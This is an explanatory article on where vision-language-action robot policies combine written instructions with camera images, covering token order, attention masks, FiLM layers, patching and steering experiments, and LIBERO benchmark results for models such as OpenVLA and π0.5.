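# Where vision-language-action models combine the instruction with what they see

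## How a robot policy turns an image and an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Roboticists also call it a robot policy. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. This VLM, the policy's backbone, has already learned many associations between words and pictures. Developers hope these will help the robot follow instructions about objects that rarely appear in the much smaller set of robot recordings. Researchers have only recently begun to study how well this works and through which internal steps. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from a few models whose weights anyone can download.

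Take a table with an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction "pick up the banana". Somewhere between the camera and the motors, the word "banana" has to become "that object there". *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a study built on scenes of just this kind, splits the problem into three variables. The visual variable V maps each object to its place on the table. The semantic variable S is the object that the instruction requests. The geometric variable G is the place to reach for:

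$$G = V(S)$$

Here S is the banana, V maps the banana to the right-hand side, and G is therefore the right-hand side. S comes from the words and V comes from the picture, so determining G requires both. This step, which links the instruction to a particular object or region, is called binding. It could happen in the vectors that represent pieces of the picture or in those that represent words. It could also fail to happen at all. If the banana was on the right in every training recording, a policy that has only learned to go right will look like one that finds bananas.

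### From pixels and words to tokens

The models in question are transformers. A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates every vector layer by layer.

OpenVLA is the easiest model to follow. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter policy built on the language model Llama 2 and trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Two vision encoders process the same 224-by-224-pixel camera image. Each outputs 256 patch vectors, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025); the model joins the two vectors for each patch and projects the result into the space that Llama 2 uses for words. The image therefore enters the language model as 256 tokens, one for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid, and our banana may cover about six of them.

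A tokenizer splits the instruction into words and word fragments and looks up a vector for each, and these are the instruction tokens. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come first, followed by a fixed question about what action the robot should take, with the instruction inserted in it, and then a short cue for the output. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives this order and also the one for π0.5, the policy from the company Physical Intelligence that most of the later experiments use. The π0.5 input starts with images from several cameras, followed by a start marker, the task instruction and a newline. The text positions after the instruction mean little in themselves, but a model can gather information there before it acts. A position with that role is called a readout token.

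Up to this point, the instruction has normally had no effect on how the model processes the image. The vision encoder produces the same vectors for the banana patches whether the instruction names the banana or the apple. One exception is OpenVLA-OFT+, a later variant of OpenVLA, which adds modules that adjust the visual features inside the encoders based on the average of the instruction's embeddings.

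### What a layer does

Each token has a running state, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. The adding happens partly through attention. From each token's state the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together determine how strongly *i* draws on *j*, and what it then receives is *j*'s value. Leaving out details such as the several attention heads that work in parallel:

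$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{query}_i \cdot \mathrm{key}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{state}_i \leftarrow \mathrm{state}_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathrm{value}_j$$

The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention mask $m_{ij}$ determines which tokens can read which others. It is zero where reading is allowed and minus infinity where it is not. A causal mask lets a token read only earlier tokens, while a bidirectional mask lets every token read every other.

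Now suppose that an image token covering the banana can attend to the instruction. Its query can match the key of the word "banana", and the value it receives can change its state, so that from this layer on the token differs from what it would have been under "pick up the apple". Information can also flow the other way, with the word token "banana" attending to the patches that show the fruit and picking up information about their location. The architecture of a bidirectional model allows both directions, and training could produce either, or both at different depths.

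### From states to movement

OpenVLA generates movements as text tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers that specify a small change in the gripper's pose. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gives each bin its own token. These tokens overwrite the 256 least used entries in Llama's vocabulary because the tokenizer had only 100 spare ones. The language model outputs seven action tokens in a row. Each occupies an ordinary text position at the end of the sequence and draws on images and words through the same layers as any other token. The faster variant OpenVLA-OFT replaces the discrete tokens with a small network that outputs continuous numbers.

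π0.5 has a separate part for movement, the action expert. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe it, the backbone is the VLM PaliGemma with about two billion parameters, and the expert is a smaller transformer with 300 million. Both have 18 layers. The action tokens in the expert read the backbone's tokens through attention at each layer, and no backbone token ever reads an action token, so information flows one way. This has a practical consequence for experimenters. The images and the instruction form a prefix whose keys and values the backbone computes once for each new observation, and anyone who replaces this stored prefix replaces everything the expert has to go on. In demonstrations in real homes π0.5 goes through one more step, in which it first outputs a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements from that text and no longer from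 the original command.

The expert generates its movements by flow matching. It begins with random noise in the shape of an action chunk (in π0.5, the next 50 actions) and moves it in small steps towards a sensible movement. At every step it predicts a velocity *v*, the direction in which the noisy chunk should change:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta \, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

The time τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), δ is the step size, and *o* stands for the images and the instruction. π0.5 takes ten such steps. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the word "banana" can affect the movement only through *v*. An experimenter can hold the noise fixed, change one thing inside the network, and attribute any difference in *v* to that change.

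NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoid robots keep the two parts further apart. In *GR00T N1* (2025), a VLM encodes images and text, with 64 image tokens per frame, and passes on the representations from its twelfth layer. A second transformer, which alternates between reading its own action tokens and reading the VLM's, turns noise into 16 actions in four steps. The current version, GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, pairs the VLM Cosmos-Reason2-2B with a 32-layer action transformer. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) report in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that, by default, only every fourth layer of that action transformer can read the language tokens.

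### Three routes for the instruction

In the image route, the image tokens covering the banana attend to the word "banana", and the action tokens then attend to those image tokens. The action tokens don't need access to the words, because the image tokens already carry the information that this is the fruit to fetch. In the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves. Zhang and colleagues call these the grounding pathway and the direct pathway, and in π0.5 they can block each one separately by preventing either the image tokens or the action tokens from attending to the instruction. In the remaining route, readout tokens gather information from the image and the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to the readout tokens.

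Not every policy has all three routes. The image route requires a mask that lets image tokens attend to text that comes after them, which π0.5 has and many other models lack. *LangForce* (2026) places 64 learned readout tokens after the image and text and passes only their final states to the action part, so the instruction can affect the movement only through these tokens. By contrast, the GR00T models and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, pass on the states of all input tokens.

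The direct route from instruction to action can carry information about the image as well as the words. In both OpenVLA and π0.5, instruction tokens can attend to image tokens, so after some layers the hidden state at "banana" may include the banana's location. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the instruction therefore removes both the word and anything its token has picked up from the scene. If the arm then misses the banana, either loss could explain it.

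### Probes, patches, blocks and steering vectors

Researchers in this field mostly use four tools, each for a different question. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from comparing answers to different questions.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal states. To build one, you run the policy a few hundred times, half with "pick up the banana" and half with "pick up the apple", and store the state of one token at one layer. You then fit a weighted sum of that state's entries that separates the two halves, and test it on runs that weren't used for fitting. If the classifier gets those right, the requested fruit is decodable at that token and layer. This doesn't show that later layers use the information. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) in which the identity of the requested object can remain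 decodable while the arm reaches for a different one. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses what a probe can decode.

Activation patching is the main intervention. It takes three runs.

- In the clean run the instruction is "pick up the banana", and the experimenter stores the internal states.
- In the corrupted run the picture is the same and the instruction is "pick up the apple".
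- The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that at one layer and one set of tokens the experimenter pastes in the state from the clean run.

If the arm now swings to the banana, the pasted state carried enough to redirect it. Wulff and Cangelosi score the result by the change in the policy's prediction error. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* measures the path of the arm. With $\tau_o$ for the path in the unpatched run, $\tau_{ref}$ for the path when the instruction names the other object in the same scene, and $\tau_{patch}$ for the path after patching, the shift score is

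$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{patch} - \tau_o,\; \tau_{ref} - \tau_o \rangle}{\lVert \tau_{ref} - \tau_o \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not move the arm's path from the apple toward the banana, 0.5 means it moved the path halfway, and 1 means it moved it all the way. All runs use the same starting noise, because otherwise the paths would differ for reasons unrelated to the patch. The method takes a lot of compute because each combination of layer and tokens needs its own run. Attribution patching takes less, using gradients to estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

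Attention blocking, also called attention knockout or masking, removes a connection between tokens, whereas patching adds a state. The experimenter sets the mask term $m_{ij}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs of tokens, in one layer or in all of them, and then has the robot attempt the task. In the banana example, one could stop all action tokens from reading the instruction and count how often the gripper still reaches the right fruit. If it never does, the policy needed that connection, at least under this particular cut. A cut might also do damage because the network was not trained with such gaps, and Shi and colleagues check for this by cutting something that should be irrelevant. In OpenVLA, hiding the newline token from the action tokens lowers the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, while hiding the whole prompt lowers it by 70.5.

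A steering vector is a direction in a model's state space that experimenters add to the running model to change its behaviour predictably. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds one in VLMs by comparing an object's image tokens under a question that refers to it (such as how many shapes are red, when the object is a red heart) with the same tokens under a question that does not. The average difference is a vector for "this is what the question is about". The experimenters then show the model a picture with one green shape and a blue cross and ask how many green shapes there are. When they add the vector to the blue cross's tokens, the model answers two. Such a result shows that the direction is enough to change the output, but not whether the model ordinarily relies on it or what else the vector disturbs.

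Each method has weaknesses beyond these, and conclusions hold best where two of them agree.

### Test beds: LIBERO and its variants

Most of the experiments run in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to study how robots learn one task after another (*LIBERO*, 2023). It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. A task counts as done when conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" hold in the simulator. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, and the scene has two identical bowls that differ only in position. In LIBERO-Object, each task uses a different object. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same, and only what the robot should do with them changes. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks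 with several steps.

The suites differ in how much a policy needs the instruction. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same arrangement of objects, so a policy that ignores the instruction cannot do well. Where each task has its own arrangement, a policy can sometimes identify the task from the image alone, so a high score is weak evidence that it uses the instruction.

Standard LIBERO tests also reuse the training tasks, with object positions shifted too slightly for a person to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) exposes this problem by changing one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Policies that score above 90 percent on the original benchmark fall to nearly zero when objects move or the request changes. π0.5 did best, scoring 38 percent on LIBERO-Goal after position changes,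 while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing from the table, the arm still moved to where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on empty air.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds LIBERO-CF, 50 tasks that mostly keep LIBERO's familiar arrangements but ask for something else that is feasible there and rare or absent in training. It measures the grounding rate, the share of runs in which the gripper touches the named object, whether or not the task succeeds. This is a better measure of binding than task success, because a robot that goes to the right banana and drops it has still connected the word with the object. Zhang and colleagues similarly record where the gripper first closes, and count it as a reach if it closes on the requested object.

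With that measure, an experimenter can distinguish three kinds of policy by making two edits. One is to move the named object without changing the instruction, and the other is to change the instruction to name another object in the same scene.

| What determines the destination | Named object moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object named |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | Where the object stood in training | Where the scene's original task took place |
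| A place recalled from the instruction | Where the object stood in training | Where the newly named object stood in training |
| The instruction applied to the current image | Where the object is now | Where the newly named object is now |

The top row shows the scene shortcut, in which the policy does the task it associates with a familiar scene, regardless of the instruction. The middle row shows the instruction shortcut, in which the policy goes to where the named object stood in training, even if the object is now elsewhere. Moving the object doesn't reveal which shortcut the policy is using, because both send the arm to the same spot, which is now empty or holds a different object. A test can distinguish them by naming another object that stood somewhere else during its own training task.

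Both edits also work outside LIBERO. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested them on a policy fine-tuned to put a named fruit on a plate. When "pear" was changed to "peach" in the instruction and the scene stayed the same, the arm still went for the pear in all ten episodes. When the instruction stayed the same and the target was swapped with another object, the arm grasped the right one in 3 of 18 episodes. It may have reached for the right fruit more often than that, because the score does not distinguish reaching for the wrong fruit from reaching for the right one and fumbling it.

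### Four views

Researchers have interpreted experiments like these in four ways. Two of the interpretations concern where binding takes place and two concern whether binding controls the movement at all, so more than one could be true of a single model.

On the first view, language changes the image tokens, so that the patches over the banana are marked as the object the instruction refers to. The steering experiment with the blue cross suggests that this happens in VLMs. On the second view, the word tokens and the text positions after them collect information from the image until they encode the place to reach for. On the third view, which *Encoded but Not in Control* represents, the instruction can be decoded from inside the model, but the familiar scene determines the task. On the fourth view, the instruction steers the arm by recalling a learned movement. *When Instructions Retrieve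 Trajectories* (2026) replaced the stored prefix of π0.5 with that of another task, and the arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 in the controls.

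## When image tokens can read the instruction

Whether a policy can use the image route at all depends on two design choices, the order of the tokens and the attention mask. Take a model that puts the image tokens first and uses a causal mask. In the first layer, an image token can read only itself and the image tokens before it, and none of these depend on the instruction. Its state after that layer is therefore the same for "pick up the banana" and "pick up the apple". The second layer starts from identical states under the same restriction, so its results are identical too, and this continues all the way up. With $h_i^{\ell}$ for the state of token *i* after layer $\ell$:

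$$h_i^{\ell+1} = f_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

If none of the starting states $h_1^0, \dots, h_i^0$ depend on the instruction, no later state of token *i* does either. Adding layers or training longer can't change this. Fixed text ahead of the image, such as a system prompt, doesn't change it either, because it is the same for every task.

The argument fails if the instruction comes before the image, or if the mask is bidirectional. An image token can then read the instruction in the first layer.

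### A worked example

Suppose a model with one attention layer receives the table scene as three tokens: a patch showing the apple on the left, a patch showing the banana on the right, and one word, either "banana" or "apple". Its trained queries and keys give the word and the patch it names a score of ln 8 (about 2.1) in both directions, and every other pair a score of 0. The softmax exponentiates these scores, giving 8 and 1, before normalizing them.

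Each token passes on two numbers, a mark and a position. The word's mark is 1, meaning "requested", and its position is 0. Each patch has a mark of 0 and a position of −1 for left or +1 for right. When the mask is bidirectional and the instruction is "banana", the banana patch gives the word a weight of 8/(8+1+1) = 0.8 and so receives a mark of 0.8. The apple patch weights all three tokens equally and so receives a mark of 0.33.

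| Order and mask | Word | Mark added to banana patch | Mark added to apple patch | Position added to word token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image first, causal | banana | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Image first, causal | apple | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Bidirectional | banana | 0.80 | 0.33 | +0.7 |
| Bidirectional | apple | 0.33 | 0.80 | −0.7 |
| Word first, causal | banana | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Word first, causal | apple | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0 |

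When the image comes first and the model uses a causal mask, the image tokens cannot read the instruction, so neither instruction marks the patches of the fruit it names. The model can still solve the task because the word token for that fruit picks up its location. This setup therefore prevents binding in the image tokens but not in the word tokens.

Putting the instruction first lets the image tokens attend to it, but then the instruction tokens can't attend to the image. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) points out that in VLMs generally, either order leaves one of the two without access to the other. The paper instead changes the attention mask so that the image stays first but its tokens can also attend to the text, while the answer tokens remain causal. According to the paper, this does not require retraining the language model from scratch.

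### What a closed route means for experiments

In a model with a closed route, image tokens cannot read the instruction, so their vectors are identical in two runs that differ only in the instruction. Patching them from one run into the other therefore has no effect, whatever the model has learned.

Probes can mislead in the opposite direction. In the LIBERO suites where the scene reveals the task, a probe can identify the task from image tokens that received no information from the instruction. To show that the instruction has reached the image tokens, the probe must distinguish between two instructions given with the same picture.

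The same blocking experiment can also remove different connections in different models. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and text tokens in both π0.5 and OpenVLA while the model was building up its context. In π0.5, the block stops image tokens from attending to text and text tokens from attending to the image. In OpenVLA, image tokens never attend to text, so the block only stops text tokens from attending to the image. OpenVLA's success rate still fell from between 58 and 75.5 percent to zero on all four LIBERO suites, and image tokens losing access to the text can't have contributed to that drop.

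This assumes that the pictures are the same under both instructions. Once the arm starts moving towards the banana, the cameras show the movement, so the image tokens differ between the two instructions under any mask. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* therefore patches only at the first time step, when the robot is still in the same state in both runs. Policies that also receive older frames get even more information about the instruction from the images. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a policy trained entirely in simulation, whose main version also receives a frame from about half a second earlier.

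### Which models leave the route open

In OpenVLA, image tokens cannot attend to the instruction because the image patches come before the prompt in a causal language model. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports the same restriction in MolmoBot and its relative MolmoAct2. Connecting the action part more closely to the backbone does not remove it. In MolmoAct2, according to *MolmoAct2* (2026), each of the action expert's 36 layers reads the keys and values of the matching backbone layer. The image tokens contain no information about the instruction at any of these layers.

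π0.5 has an open route because its images and instruction share a bidirectional prefix. This comes from PaliGemma, whose mask lets all input tokens read one another. But the backbone alone does not settle the matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned a range of VLMs into robot policies with as few additions as possible, and two of them were PaliGemma models. They put the image tokens in PaliGemma's bidirectional prefix and the instruction in the part after it, which is causal. They chose this format to match the way PaliGemma learned to generate text. Image tokens can then read each other but not the instruction, so a backbone that has an open route in π0.5 has a closed one here.

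"Bidirectional" in the description of a model can therefore mean two different things. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how VLMs separate objects from their background, writes out the narrower kind. A token at position *q* may read a token at position *k* if

$$(q \in \mathcal{I} \text{ and } k \in \mathcal{I}) \;\text{ or }\; q \ge k$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image positions. This lets a patch in the top left corner read one in the bottom right, which a causal mask forbids. It does nothing for the image route if the instruction comes after the image.

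Developers can also let image tokens read the instruction in a backbone that normally runs causally. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, uses the VLM Qwen3-VL with a bidirectional prefix, so that image and instruction tokens can read each other. The action tokens can't read the prefix directly, but they can read 32 learned readout tokens that have read it. Training phases in this restriction by raising the chance that it applies at a given step from zero to one over the first 10,000 steps.

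In *CogACT2* (2026), image tokens can read the instruction after they leave the backbone, even if the backbone's mask prevents it earlier. The backbone passes all its final image and text tokens to an action transformer, which keeps updating the image tokens and lets every token read every other at every layer. Someone who looked only at the backbone could therefore wrongly conclude that image tokens cannot read the instruction.

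| Model | Order | Mask | Can image tokens read the instruction? | Can instruction tokens read the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Image, instruction | Causal | No | Yes |
| MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 | Image, instruction | No reading of the later instruction from image positions | No | Yes |
| PaliGemma in VLM4VLA | Image, instruction | Bidirectional within the image, causal after it | No | Yes |
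| π0.5 | Images, instruction | Bidirectional | Yes | Yes |
| Pelican-VLA 0.5 | Images placed within the text | Bidirectional | Yes | Yes |
| CogACT2 (action transformer) | Any | All tokens read all | Yes | Yes |
| FoMoVLA | Instruction, image | Causal | Yes | No |

Wulff and Cangelosi describe limited access to language tokens in GR00T N1.7's action transformer. This restricts how much of the instruction the action transformer can get directly from those tokens, but it does not affect whether image tokens inside the backbone have already attended to the instruction.

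### Putting the instruction first

*FoMoVLA* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), in the last row of the table, is the clearest case of a team choosing the order for the image route. The team wanted each image token to predict how the thing it shows would move during the next chunk of actions. That motion depends on the task, since a banana will move across the table if the robot has to pick it up, but will stay where it is if the robot has to pick up the apple. Image tokens can't predict this without reading the instruction, so the team moved the text to the front.

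The training signal comes from CoTracker-v3, an existing program that follows points through a video. The model has 64 image tokens in an 8-by-8 grid. The tracker records how far and in what direction the centre of each cell moves in every frame of the action chunk, and a small added network learns to predict these displacements from the token's final state. In a second task, 16 extra tokens predict the visual features of the last frame, and another module lets the image tokens use that prediction when they estimate motion. The prediction networks are used only in training. The 16 extra tokens remain when the robot runs, and the image tokens keep what they learned.

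Average success on LIBERO rose from 96.5 percent for the base model to 97.8 with point tracking alone and 98.8 with the full method. On RoboCasa GR-1 Tabletop, a set of 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, the corresponding figures were 47.8, 55.6 and 56.9 percent. In a version of LIBERO with reworded instructions, FoMoVLA reached 94 percent, compared with 88.5 for StarVLA, the family of models it builds on.

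We can't attribute these gains to the order of the tokens, because Li and colleagues report no comparison in which only the order changes, and extra training on motion might help an image-first model too. Accurate motion predictions also don't prove that the image tokens use the instruction. The full model's average error on moving points was 2.3 pixels, against 3.8 without the module that links the two tasks, but Li and colleagues measured this on training scenes from LIBERO-Long, where the arrangement alone often reveals the task. A better test would be to show the model the same picture twice, with a different instruction each time, and see whether the predicted motion shifts from one object to the other.

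The order also has a drawback, as in the worked example. FoMoVLA's instruction tokens never attend to the image, so they can't store the banana's location. The binding has to happen in the image tokens, the extra tokens or the action tokens.

### Language inside the vision encoder

The mask argument starts from the assumption that image tokens don't depend on the instruction when they enter the language model. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) breaks that assumption. A FiLM layer computes a scale γ and a shift β from the instruction and applies them to the features *F* of every patch:

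$$F' = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

The symbol ⊙ means each feature has its own multiplier. Suppose the banana patch has the features (1, 0) for yellow and red, and the apple patch has (0, 1). If "banana" produces γ = (1, 0) and β = 0, the banana patch becomes (2, 0) and the apple patch stays the same. If "apple" produces γ = (0, 1) and β = 0, the banana patch stays the same and the apple patch becomes (0, 2). The patch features therefore depend on the instruction before any attention mask is applied.

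RT-1, a robot policy that Google researchers published in 2022, relies on this entirely. Its FiLM layers sit in the image network, and the transformer after it receives image tokens but no instruction tokens, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the image features. The extra modules in OpenVLA-OFT+'s vision encoders are also FiLM layers, but this model keeps ordinary instruction tokens as well. Blocking attention inside its language model therefore leaves part of the instruction's influence in place.

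FiLM is less selective than attention because it applies the same γ and β to every patch. It can strengthen whatever looks yellow, but it cannot pick out a location by itself. When a scene contains two identical bowls, as in LIBERO-Spatial, FiLM helps only if the encoder's features already distinguish a bowl by what is next to it.

### Open routes that a model may not use

The available comparisons do not show a large advantage for models whose image tokens can attend to the instruction, although none of them isolates the effect of the attention mask. The MolmoBot team trained a copy of π0, which has a bidirectional prefix like π0.5, on the same simulated data as their own model. *MolmoB0T* reports that the copy succeeded in 41.5 percent of simulated trials on average, while the single-frame MolmoBot, whose image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, reached 61.6 percent. The two models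 also have different backbones, which could easily account for the gap.

*VLM4VLA* offers a closer match, because both policies use PaliGemma. On Calvin, a benchmark where the robot gets five tasks in a row in one scene, the version with the closed route completes 3.506 tasks on average and a reproduction of π0 completes 3.509. The reproduction has its own action expert and a different training objective, and its success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between repeated runs. Still, a robot given five different tasks in the same scene should need its instructions, and the closed route did not stop this one from following them. A clean test would train one policy twice on the same data, changing only the mask.

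An open mask guarantees even less about what a trained model does. If all the scores in the worked example are set to zero, each patch under the bidirectional mask receives a mark of one third, whichever fruit the word names. The image tokens then attend to the instruction but get no information from it about which fruit to fetch. Training has to produce the matching queries and keys, and it may not do so if the word tokens or the familiar scene already suffice. In π0.5, training did put usable instruction information in the image tokens, since patching in image tokens from a run with the other instruction redirects the arm.

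## The view that language rewrites the image tokens

If language rewrites the image tokens, the patches that show the banana should differ depending on whether the banana is the requested object, and the model's output should depend on that difference. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026), the study with the blue cross, provides the most direct evidence for both, though in VLMs rather than robots. It used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Both have causal masks, so the researchers put the question before the image to let the image tokens attend to it.

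Most of their pictures contain three shapes on a grid, each in one of six colours and one of six forms. Each shape covers exactly 4 by 4 image tokens, so the researchers know which 16 tokens represent the red heart and can compare them under different questions.

### A mark on the object in question

The researchers use counting questions (how many red shapes are there?), yes/no questions (is there a red shape?) and spatial questions (which object is to the left of the blue square?). In the early to middle layers, a linear probe can detect from an object's image tokens whether the question refers to that object. The probe's accuracy stays at chance when the question is replaced with an empty prompt or a caption that only lists coloured shapes. Song, Lepori and Pavlick call the information the probe detects a reference representation, which marks the object that matters for the question.

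Word matching might explain part of this. The tokens of a red heart might reflect only that the word "red" came earlier, whatever the question asks about red things. The spatial task counts against that explanation, because "What object is left of the blue square?" mentions neither the colour nor the shape of the object it refers to.

The steering vectors come from pairs of questions that differ only in what they refer to. For counting and yes/no, one question names an attribute the object has and the other names an attribute that nothing in the picture has. Some pairs instead set "red" against "not red", which helps with the word-matching problem, since both questions contain the word "red" but only one refers to the red heart. The spatial pairs swap left for right, or above for below. With $h_\ell(o, p)$ for the image tokens of object *o* after layer $\ell$ under question *p*, the vector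 is the average difference over many pairs:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(o_n, p_n^{+}) - h_\ell(o_n, p_n^{-})\right]$$

Here $p^{+}$ refers to the object and $p^{-}$ does not. As with the blue cross, the researchers multiply the vector by a coefficient and add it to the tokens of an object that the question is not about. They then check whether the model answers as if the question were about that object.

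This works almost every time in the yes/no and spatial tasks, and about 60 percent of the time in counting. Song, Lepori and Pavlick accept that the mark may not be the only mechanism in counting. A count has to combine information from all the objects, so a mark on one of them may not be enough.

Random vectors serve as the baseline, but they can also succeed when damage alone produces the desired answer. For example, if the model stops recognizing the only red shape, its count falls from one to zero and its "yes" becomes "no". Random vectors need larger coefficients to have this effect, so the researchers kept the coefficients of their own vectors below the level at which random vectors start to work. Damage is also a poor explanation for a count that goes up or a spatial answer that switches to one particular other object.

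The vectors also work on tasks and images other than those they were built from. A vector built from counting questions can change the answer to a yes/no or spatial question, and vectors built only from the coloured shapes work on 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. On the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B responds best to vectors from the same task, but vectors from other tasks still do far better than random ones. The test for spatial questions was fairly strict, because the model had to name the new object and leave out the one it had named before. This transfer is the best reason to think that the vectors contain something as general as "this is the object in question", rather than a direction for red or for the word "count".

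The case is a little weaker for InternVL3-8B. Adding the "not" pairs made its counting and yes/no vectors work less well, so the researchers left those pairs out. Those two vectors could therefore partly reflect word matching, though the spatial vector doesn't have this problem.

### Stronger colours and shapes

The second finding concerns the features of the object. Song, Lepori and Pavlick call it attribute modulation: the question makes some of an object's attributes stronger in its image tokens. To measure this they need a direction for each attribute, which they call a concept vector. For "red", they average the states of all red objects, subtract the average over all objects, and scale the result to length one. They do this separately for each of the 16 positions within an object. The strength of attribute *a* in object *o* is then the average projection over those positions, and modulation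 is the change in that projection between two questions:

$$\mathrm{Proj}(o,a,p) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} h_i(o,p)\cdot V_i^{a}, \qquad \Delta(o,a) = \mathrm{Proj}(o,a,p^{+}) - \mathrm{Proj}(o,a,p^{-})$$

The simplest test asks the model to focus on either the shape or the colour of each object. Compared with a neutral request for a description, the shape prompt makes a red heart's tokens project more strongly onto "heart" and barely changes their projection onto "red". The colour prompt does the opposite. Compared directly with the colour prompt, the shape prompt also lowers the projection onto shapes that are not in the picture, so it doesn't just push every token towards shapes in general. The effect is larger for shape than for colour, and the tokens remain organized mainly by shape even when the prompt asks about colour.

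Two other tests use questions that don't mention the attributes. In one, two large shapes overlap, and the prompt asks for the shape in front or the one behind. Asking for either shape strengthens that shape's colour and form, while attributes absent from the picture hardly change. However, each shape fills almost the whole picture and the researchers average over all image tokens, so this test cannot show which tokens changed.

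The left/right test compares "left of the blue square" with "right of the blue square" and looks only at the tokens of one object at a time. In the late layers, an object's tokens encode its colour and form more strongly when the question refers to it, while absent attributes change much less.

The front/back result may depend on how simple the pictures are. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined photographs of different objects and asked VLMs which of 16 options best described the result. One photograph partly covers another in one set of pictures, and the two are side by side in a different set. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the object in a given place, under a neutral prompt and when the prompt asked for the object in that place.

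| Model | Foreground | Background | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 51.9 → 75.7 | 48.1 → 68.1 | 72.2 → 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9 → 68.4 | 47.1 → 63.2 | 53.3 → 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.4 → 54.6 | 45.6 → 58.7 | 47.2 → 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 55.3 → 54.9 | 44.7 → 53.5 | 61.9 → 99.8 |

The models follow "left" almost perfectly and "foreground" only partly, or not at all. Gavrikov and colleagues also found that several of the cues that respond poorly to prompting are hard to decode from the image tokens with a linear probe. A question can hardly strengthen a feature that the vision encoder has not made available. These experiments measured answers, not changes in the image tokens, so they don't contradict the modulation result, but I expect the separation of front and back to shrink in cluttered scenes.

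### Mark first, sharpen later

Attribute modulation starts several layers after the reference mark can first be decoded. Song, Lepori and Pavlick therefore propose that the middle layers first mark the object the question refers to, and the later layers then strengthen its relevant features and weaken competing ones. In our table scene, the banana's tokens would first acquire the mark and then represent more clearly the features of the banana that matter for the robot's task.

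To test whether the later stage affects the answer, the researchers froze the tokens of the referred-to object. From a chosen layer on, these tokens kept their current state while the rest of the model ran normally. The measure was the gap between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{colour of the referred-to object}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{colour of the other object})$$

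Freezing narrowed the gap at every starting layer the researchers tried, including the last ones, where modulation is strongest. The same happened for shape. So the model keeps doing something useful in those tokens until late in its computation.

Freezing the image tokens is an imprecise test because it stops every update to them, not just those the question causes. It also gives the late layers token states from an earlier layer, which they never receive in normal operation. A more precise test would replace only the late-layer tokens with those from a run with the opposite question, leaving the question's earlier effect on the tokens unchanged.

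A further experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers added or subtracted concept vectors at layers 20, 22 and 24, in the tokens of either the referred-to object or the other object. Adding the vector for the correct colour raised the model's confidence and subtracting it lowered it, and confidence varied over a much wider range when the change was made in the referred-to object's tokens. The answer therefore depends more on the attributes stored in that object's tokens than on attributes stored elsewhere.

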